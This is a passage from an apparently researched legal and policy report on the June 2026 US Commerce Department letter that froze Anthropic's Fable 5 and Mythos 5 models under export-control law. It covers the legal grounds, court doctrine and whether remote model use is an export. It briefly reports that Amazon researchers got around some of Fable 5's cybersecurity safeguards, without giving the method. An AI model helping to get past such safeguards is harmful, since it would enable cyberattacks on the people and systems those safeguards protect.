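# Can informal US government controls on frontier AI models survive in court and let firms plan?

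## What are informal controls on AI models, and what happened in June 2026?

An informal control is a restriction a government imposes by letter, guidance, press release or request instead of by statute or published regulation. The most far-reaching US example involving AI began on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent a private letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The letter required a government licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could access the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that night. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, also by letter, without having published a rule.

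Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were frontier models, meaning they were among the most capable AI systems at the time. The department restricted them under export-control law. That law's terms were developed for goods, blueprints and source code, and they don't neatly fit a program running on a remote server.

### Licences, foreign persons and deemed exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. It gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and applies published rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export licence is the bureau's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Most civilian exports don't need a licence, and whether one is required depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

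Under the regulations, an export can take place entirely inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, and any organisation not formed under US law. An engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa is therefore a foreign person, but a colleague with a green card is not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* attributes the practical difficulty to the word "release", because it is unclear what a company releases when it only lets somebody use a model.

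A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run a copy. Ordinary users never receive the weights. They type a prompt into a website or send it through an API (an interface that lets one program call another over the internet), and the developer's servers send back an answer. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on the weights alone would affect the developer's own foreign staff but not these users. Whether use over the internet counts as an export was unsettled when the letter arrived.

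### Statutes, rules, orders, guidance and requests

The government can restrict a company in several ways, which differ in whom they bind and what has to happen first. Congress can pass a statute, which binds everyone it covers until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An agency acting under a statute can issue a legislative rule, which has the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies work, normally requires the agency to publish a proposal and take public comments before issuing the rule. Published rules can be short-lived too. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of advanced models, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule.

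An informed letter, also called an "is-informed" letter, is an order that binds only the company that receives it. BIS privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for stated exports, and the requirement takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before introducing public restrictions. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads BIS, told a House committee that an informed letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

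Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or plans to enforce it. It is not supposed to bind anyone by itself, but companies make decisions based on it. For example, the cloud-computing industry has relied for years on three BIS advisory opinions about remote access to software, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

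A request has no legal force, and a company that gets one has to guess what the official will do if it declines. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI relied on requests. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. The order had no mechanism for stopping a release, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department stopped a release using an instrument the order did not mention.

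"Informal" describes how officials make a control, not how strongly it binds companies. A request may be safe to refuse, but the letter of 12 June carried the threat of criminal and civil penalties.

### The release and the letter of 12 June

Anthropic unveiled an earlier version of Mythos in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts, so the company gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them repair their own systems first. On Tuesday 9 June it released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against dangerous uses, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

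A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and received no objection. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested Fable and approved it for launch days earlier.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and they referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that at least five other companies contacted senior officials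 that evening and the next morning.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The models were still running when the deadline passed. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

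In Axios's chronology, the 90 minutes applied to the demand made in the telephone call, hours before the order, although several news reports describe it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. The difference matters legally because no licence requirement yet backed the demand made in the call, while the letter imposed one with immediate effect. The 90-minute figure comes only from people on Anthropic's side.

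Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's account. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly covered deemed exports. The letter explained how to apply and cited as legal grounds an ECRA provision on emerging technologies and an EAR provision on foreign military intelligence.

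Those terms did not bar a US citizen in Ohio from using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign persons living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, and each one who gained access was a possible violation. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m., while its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, described Fable as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

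### How the restriction ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington over the weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan found that the talks had ended by Tuesday, with the controls still in place and the next steps unclear.

On Sunday 14 June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to end the directive. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories granted that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but said they were "not uniquely good", and that many signatories used other models, some open-source, for the same work. They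 did not regard what the Amazon researchers had obtained as an offensive capability. They argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous when Chinese models were "only months behind", a passage quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They also asked for an open and scientific process for judging such risks in future.

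On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a dozen questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had held other companies' models to the same standard, what would make it lift the requirement, and who would decide. On 23 June, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 sued to have the order set aside.

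Lutnick's second letter came on Friday 26 June. It noted "significant progress" and removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could still change the list "at any time" and "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction.

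The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while the version Anthropic judged safe enough for the public stayed unavailable. This surprising order makes more sense if the department cared mainly about who was using the models, because access can be limited to vetted organisations only without a public launch. On the same day OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of partners at the government's request.

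On Tuesday 30 June, a third letter withdrew the controls on both models. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes Lutnick on what Anthropic had agreed to do. The company would "proactively" look for and deal with security risks in the models, tell the government of any malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models".

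Anthropic announced commitments of its own the same day. It had trained a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but also stopped more harmless requests during routine programming. It promised designated government partners early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of serious weaknesses in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. A set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and the company was still negotiating access for its wider group of partners in the US and abroad.

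### Why it happened, according to each side

Officials gave more than one reason. The letter of 12 June cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which drew on a copy seen by Reuters. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the letter, an administration official emphasized another company's claim to have bypassed the model's safeguards. The claim had alarmed the administration, which tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the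 company refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already poor. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

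Kessler later told the House committee that the department's action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no specifics and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. When the company tested the findings in Amazon's report, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. It argued that no developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass, and that a standard requiring this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company, according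 to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it used a transparent process set by statute.

The two accounts conflict most directly over how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says that no one had told it of a national security threat before the 90-minute ultimatum. Both accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in which one is believed, and no published document settles the disagreement.

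The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the weakness was. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, and the signatories of the open letter took a similar view. But Anthropic gave Moussouris the report, and the government has not published any assessment it made of the risk, so outsiders have been able to examine only one side's technical case.

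The administration's motive is less clear. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models control autonomous weapons or carry out domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. The administration said the export controls were unrelated to that dispute, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, linked the two, writing on X that "every passing day" vindicated the decision to throw the company out of the Pentagon. The controls also did not cover OpenAI's models. An official said this was because rival models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test results if the government acted because of the bypass, but easier if it acted because of what Mythos could do with its safeguards off.

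### Surviving in court and planning ahead

The episode raises two separate questions. The first is whether a court would uphold a control of this kind if someone challenged it. Lawyers disagreed from the first week. Rozenshtein thought the letter had "at least a facially plausible legal framework" behind it, whereas Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune it was "on very shaky legal ground". The timing makes the question harder to answer, because the department withdrew the controls a week after the customer sued. A court generally cannot decide a case that has become moot, meaning that the dispute has ended.

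The other question is whether firms can plan around these controls. A developer deciding whether to launch a model, or a hospital deciding whether to depend on one, needs some idea of what would trigger a restriction, how long it would last and what would end it. The administration's explanations implied different end points. A company can repair a weak safeguard, but it can do little to speed up the government's work on its own networks, and a concern about foreign military intelligence has no obvious end. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that companies were now aware his bureau could restrict their models if they stayed outside the voluntary process. Companies can conclude from this that they might receive a letter, but not what would prompt one.

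Even if a court found that the Commerce Department had every power it claimed, the next developer would still be unable to tell whether its model was at risk. A control that no court would uphold can also shape behaviour for years if nobody challenges it in court. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the matter told Axios the day after the shutdown, calling the result a de facto licensing regime. Three months after the controls ended, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on the prospectus Anthropic prepared for selling shares to the public that autumn. In it, Anthropic warned investors that government actions and attitudes towards the company could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation.

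## What law does an informed letter rest on?

An informed letter rests on a short clause that recurs throughout Part 744 of the EAR, the part that restricts exports based on who will use an item and for what purpose. The rest of the EAR relies mainly on a public list, where an exporter looks up its product and uses the entry and the destination to determine whether it needs a licence. Part 744 can require a licence even for an item that is not on the list, and the recurring clause lets BIS impose that requirement on an individual company by informing it.

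BIS clearly has the power to send such letters. But each clause sets conditions, and it is doubtful that the 12 June letter met those in the two provisions Lutnick cited.

### How the letters work

Most restrictions in Part 744 combine two rules. An exporter needs a licence to send an item that it knows is going to a forbidden use, such as a missile programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also inform an exporter that it needs a licence because the bureau sees an "unacceptable risk" of such a use, and the requirement then applies whatever the exporter knew or suspected. *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) describes the power as applying to "specific items going to specific entities or destinations". Each letter states which items or activities it covers, how BIS will judge licence applications and how to submit one.

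BIS also sends warnings that impose no licence requirement. A "red flag" letter tells a company that one of its customers may have passed on earlier shipments illegally. The company can still sell to that customer once it has resolved the concern. If it ships before then, BIS treats the warning as an aggravating factor in any later penalty case. A company that receives an informed letter must get a licence or stop shipping, whatever its own view of the risk.

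Under the clauses on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons, notice must come from a designated senior BIS official or at that official's direction. A signed written notice must follow any oral notice within two working days. Section 744.22(b), the military-intelligence clause that Lutnick cited, contains neither condition. Lutnick heads the department and signed the June letter himself, so his authority to sign is hard to dispute. The telephone demand earlier that afternoon is easier to dispute, because section 744.22(b) lets officials require a licence but not order a shutdown, by telephone or in writing.

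The government does not publish informed letters. ECRA also bars officials from releasing licence applications, and the decisions on them, unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. But section 744.22 does not stop a company from disclosing a letter it has received, and Anthropic announced the June order within hours. If a recipient stays quiet, its competitors and customers may never learn what BIS objected to.

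A company that wants to keep exporting applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Section 744.22 of the EAR, which contains the military-intelligence clause, requires the applicant to name that section as the reason for applying and to supply everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. BIS then starts from a presumption of refusal. The State, Defense and Energy departments can also review the application under a 1995 executive order, which gives the government 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, although several kinds of delay don't count towards the limit. This procedure makes sense for a shipment to a suspect buyer, but if Anthropic had applied to serve a bank in Toronto, it would have had no military-intelligence user to describe and would still have faced the presumption of refusal.

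A company that ignores an informed letter faces the same penalties as any other exporter that ships without a required licence. Under ECRA, a wilful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting altogether.

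### Where the device came from

President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990, and the Commerce Department wrote it into regulations the following year. Until then, export controls had depended mostly on lists of sensitive goods. Weapons programmes also need ordinary pumps, valves and computers, so the new rules required a licence for any item if the exporter knew, or the department informed it, that the item was for a chemical, biological or missile programme. People in the trade call these catch-all controls.

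An exporter often doesn't know what its customer is really doing, while intelligence agencies may know but can't publish their evidence. The informing clause addressed this by letting the government act on what it knows through a private notice, without revealing how it found out.

European Union law has a similar rule. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if its national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction and some military uses in countries under an arms embargo. Article 5 applies the same rule to surveillance technology that a foreign government might use for repression.

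Informed letters began under an older export law that lapsed in 2001. For the next 17 years, presidents used emergency powers to keep the EAR in force. ECRA replaced that arrangement in 2018, and the general powers it gives the department expressly include informing individual persons that they need a licence. In a June letter, four House members asked Lutnick whether he was relying on that power, which they cited as section 4813(a)(15) (Office of Rep. Liccardo). Lutnick had named only two grounds in his own letter. Courts generally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time (*SEC v. Chenery*, 1943), so government lawyers could not count on substituting a broader power later.

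### Interim controls on emerging technology

Lutnick's first ground was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA. Congress wrote the section while revising the law on foreign investment. An earlier proposal would have had the committee that screens foreign investment police technology leaving the country through business deals. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that the plan failed because it would have caught many harmless investments while leaving companies free to sell the same technology abroad in an ordinary transaction. Congress decided instead that the export-control system should do more to identify new technologies that matter for security.

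The Secretary may impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export", so a control is clearly not unlawful merely because it is addressed to one company.

But the power applies only to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) lays down a demanding procedure. The President must set up and lead a regular process with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to find technologies that are essential to national security and that certain other controls don't already cover. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would really limit its spread. The process must also include a period of public notice and comment. (The House members asked about this requirement but placed it in subsection (b)(2)(B),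 which deals with how strict a control should be. It is in subsection (a)(2)(C).)

When the letter arrived, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, no published notice had identified either model, or frontier models as a class, under this procedure. The closest was the control on model weights in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. A comment period might have brought out claims like those in the security experts' open letter about rival and Chinese models, which bear directly on two of the questions the agencies have to consider.

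The government can answer that the statute requires the *process* to include a comment period, which need not mean a separate one for each technology. In November 2018, the department asked the public how it should identify emerging technologies across 14 categories, including artificial intelligence (Ambrose, 2018). Officials could also argue that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if they had to wait for public comments before sending a letter.

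That second argument is weaker than it sounds. "Interim" has a clear meaning on the stricter reading, because the letter covers the period after the agencies have identified a technology and before BIS has published a regulation for it. The 2018 notice asked for views on how to choose technologies but did not choose any, and nobody commenting then could have discussed models that appeared more than seven years later. Unless the agencies have secretly identified the technology, section 4817(b)(1) looks like a poor basis for the letter.

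Kessler's testimony in July made this ground harder to defend. S&P Global reported that he confirmed the restriction had not gone through interagency review and maintained that it did not need to. He would be right about most letters under Part 744, since the informing clauses don't require BIS to consult anyone. But Section 4817 requires the other departments to have taken part in identifying the technology before the Secretary sends a letter, even though the letter doesn't need their signatures.

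The section contains other signs that Congress had more selective controls in mind. The Secretary may, but need not, require a licence for the sale of a finished product that a company generally makes available to its customers. He must also report actions taken under the section to eight congressional committees at least every 180 days, so Congress should learn of a control based on it before long. The government has also been more cautious in the past about applying controls to foreigners living in the United States. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration generally exempted its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rules because it worried about the effect on American business.

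### Military-intelligence users in listed countries

The other ground, section 744.22(b), requires no interagency process or public comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the section in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), after Congress directed the President to control Americans' activities connected to foreign military intelligence services.

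The clause allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence use or user of certain countries. These countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and those on two BIS lists of embargoed states and state sponsors of terrorism. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard. The section names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department for China and the GRU for Russia.

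The best argument for using a military-intelligence clause to block ordinary foreign users, odd as that seems, is that BIS only has to find an unacceptable risk. It doesn't have to show that a particular user works for military intelligence. The clause also covers the listed countries' military-intelligence users "wherever located", and a Russian GRU officer can open an account from Dubai or use someone else's in Canada. Since Anthropic could not check nationality, any foreign account could have been a route to a forbidden user. On this view, only a worldwide licence requirement would have worked that day, and the department could then let safe users back in, as it began to do two weeks later.

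The models' abilities strengthen the argument. Fortune recalled that Anthropic itself had called Mythos too risky for wide release in April, and a tool that finds ways into computer systems is clearly useful to a military intelligence service. Mayer Brown accepted that a finding of unacceptable risk had "a factual basis in public record", but called the worldwide scope unprecedented. Rozenshtein thought the department would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution. The case would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

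The wording of the clause is still a serious obstacle. A requirement that covers every export of two products to every foreigner is hard to call a requirement for "specific exports". It also doesn't match BIS's description of the power in its 2024 guidance, or its usual practice of naming particular buyers in its chip letters. If the possibility that a forbidden user could get hold of an account is alone enough to justify a worldwide restriction, the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any powerful software sold online, and the list of countries would no longer limit the power.

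The clause also covers only part of the danger, because it leaves out civilian spy agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security, which US prosecutors have tied to several large hacking campaigns. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed wider controls, including new ones on foreign security agencies, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) and a companion proposal. Two years later, Sen. Wyden's office was still urging Lutnick by letter to finish the rules on civilian intelligence and security agencies. In June 2026, the department could therefore invoke the clause against the risk of Chinese military hackers but not civilian ones.

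Officials' explanations may be good reasons to restrict a model, but section 744.22(b) requires a particular finding about foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review noted that the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Kessler spoke of the general risk of spreading the model, which he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses, and another official was concerned that the government's own networks were unprepared. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former policy adviser at the Commerce Department, wrote on X that the export laws were "not a roving license to ban unsafe products", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

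A narrower letter would have been much easier to defend. The department could have required a licence for users in the listed countries and for accounts anywhere that showed signs of a connection with those countries' armed forces. Most customers could then have kept using the model, but the risk from people who hide who they are would have remained. To uphold either version, a court would also have to accept that using a model remotely is an export.

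### What Loper Bright and the tariff ruling add

Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly one it has held consistently since the law was new. They must also respect any discretion that Congress gave the agency.

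Under Section 4817(b)(1), the Secretary is to set "appropriate" controls, and the Court in *Loper Bright* gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency room to choose. A judge would therefore probably not second-guess the choice of a letter over a regulation. But whether a technology must first go through the identification process is a question about what the statute means. The department's opinion on that question would carry little weight, especially as it had apparently never applied the section to an AI model before. The Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA, from which ECRA exempts export-control decisions, but a judge who hears a challenge on some other basis still has to interpret the statute.

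Section 744.22(b) is a regulation, so *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) applies. Under that precedent, courts can still defer to an agency's reading of its own rule, but only if the rule remains ambiguous after a judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The reading must also be reasonable, reflect the agency's considered and official position, and draw on its expertise. A court might defer to the department on what counts as an unacceptable risk, because judging that takes expertise in intelligence and technology. It is less likely to accept that "specific exports" can mean all exports.

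A challenger might also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court has used it against student-loan cancellation and a vaccine mandate. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a challenge to President Trump's emergency tariffs, six of the nine justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson considered it unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the text gave the same answer.

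Two passages in Roberts's opinion matter for export controls, although only three justices supported them. He rejected any exception for emergency statutes. He also refused to exempt the tariffs as a matter of foreign affairs, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone. But he left open "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Keeping military technology from foreign adversaries is much closer to the President's own responsibilities than taxing imports is. The three dissenters would have exempted foreign affairs more broadly.

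Roberts treated the absence of any earlier IEEPA tariff in half a century as evidence that the power did not exist. A challenger could argue similarly against the letter, because Mayer Brown found that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. But in June 2026 ECRA was less than eight years old, and AI models of this kind were newer still, so the lack of earlier examples proves less. The letter was also far smaller in scale, covering two products of one company, whereas the government had credited the tariffs with reducing the deficit by $4 trillion. A challenger would reply that scale should be measured by the power the department claimed, which was to license every foreign user of any advanced model.

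A challenger could not count on the major questions doctrine to win enough justices' votes. A textual argument looks more promising, since all six justices in the tariff majority agreed that a general word could not grant a power that Congress elsewhere grants explicitly and with limits. A challenger could make that argument about the words "identified" and "specific exports" without asking a court to decide how important AI is.

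The tariff case also shows that a measure can stay in force after courts find it unlawful. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions, and the government kept collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A company that wins its first case against a control may still have to comply with it for many more months.

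### Why emergency powers were not an easy substitute

IEEPA is a possible alternative because it lets the President prohibit exports outright. The tariff ruling did not remove that power, and Section 4817 preserves the President's authority under IEEPA. But the President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from outside the United States, and may then act only on property or transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A weakness in an American company's safeguards is not an obvious foreign threat, though foreign hackers exploiting it might be.

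Existing emergency orders offered little help. The Treasury restricts some cloud services to Russia under its sanctions, as Harvard Law Review pointed out, but it has no direct equivalent of the informed letter. A 2019 executive order on information technology targeted foreign products entering the country, so it did not fit an American product going out. BIS has an informing power under IEEPA for connected cars, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Is-informed” notices* reserves to the under secretary and officials he designates. That power applies to carmakers and importers of certain hardware, and could not cover a chatbot.

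IEEPA also has an exemption that could have defeated the whole effort. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and later widened, bars the President from using the statute to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information and informational materials in any format. In 2020 two federal district courts relied on it in blocking Commerce Department restrictions on the video app TikTok. Fable 5 answers questions with text and code, so a court might well regard the output it sends abroad as information.

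The government could respond that the Treasury's sanctions rules protect only existing materials, whereas a model's answer is created when the user asks for it. It could also cite the amendment's exception for certain export-controlled items. That exception refers to provisions of the old export statute, most of which Congress repealed in 2018, and lawyers could argue over whether it now covers controls under ECRA.

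Lutnick's choice of export-control law only partly avoided the problem. Harvard Law Review describes the Berman Amendment as a limit that the EAR lack, and section 744.22 has no such exemption. But section 4817(b)(4) forbids the Secretary to use the emerging-technology power on anything the IEEPA exemptions describe. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion, which sued on 23 June, argued that the directive exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA. Legion's complaint included the point about informational materials. If a court agreed that the models or their answers were informational materials, the department would lose the emerging-technology ground and have to defend a worldwide restriction with the military-intelligence clause alone.

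## Does using a model over the internet count as an export?

Both provisions that Lutnick cited let the Commerce Department require a licence for exports, so the June letter could restrict Anthropic's customers only if using a model over the internet exports something. Under the regulations in force in June 2026, that use probably did not export the model. An individual answer may itself be an export, which is the government's best argument, but this argument covers only some answers and the department had restricted all of them.

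### One prompt from Toronto

Suppose a programmer at a Toronto bank pastes part of the bank's payment software into Fable 5 and asks for help finding and fixing a security flaw. In a real case, Legion, the customer that sued in June, alleged that its business was significantly hurt when its Canadian teams lost access, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

The prompt travels from Canada to a server in the United States. Nothing has left the United States yet, and the EAR do not regulate imports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016).

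The server then runs the prompt through the model's weights. Apart from a provision on spacecraft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The weights and the software that runs them stay on the server, so Anthropic has not shipped or transmitted either. The letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but both require an item that is already abroad.

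The model's answer does cross the border, as text or code, and whether the EAR apply depends on what it contains. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, and Mayer Brown quotes the statutory definition of technology as "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. Other information falls outside the EAR, so Fable could send a summary of a novel to Toronto without raising an export question. A patch for the bank's payment system is software, so it probably falls under the EAR, although most such software needs no licence.

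The bank has bought a service, and in 2016 BIS explained that the EAR do not control services as such. It named two exceptions, Americans' help with certain weapons programmes and the servicing of items involved in a violation. Since 2021 the first exception has also covered some work for foreign military intelligence. That could have let the department restrict AI services to Russia's GRU without proving an export, but Lutnick cited a different section, which applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers. In any case, a Toronto bank is not a military-intelligence user.

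If the programmer, a Canadian citizen, were instead in San Francisco on a temporary visa, nothing would cross a border, so only the deemed-export rule could apply. That rule covers technology and source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. It expressly excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. The rule also requires a "release", which happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. The programmer sees the model's answer but not its weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review called it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. If it was not a release, the department had no authority to cut off foreigners living in the United States.

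### What BIS had told the cloud industry

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had considered similar questions four times before the letter. In an advisory opinion on renting out computing power, BIS (2009) concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It added that the provider need not ask about the customer's nationality. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the June shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

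The 2009 opinion is an imperfect match for Anthropic's case. It concerned a provider that rented out machines and could not see what its customers ran on them. Those customers chose their own programs, whereas Anthropic supplies the program too.

The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with a cloud company whose foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS reasoned that the company was not the exporter of its customers' data, so it could not be making a deemed export to its own staff. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that someone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter even without being an ordinary one, since that is the purpose of the word "deemed". The opinion also covered only customers' material. DeButts (2014) pointed out that foreign staff could still need a licence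 to see other controlled technology, and a developer's own weights might fall into that category.

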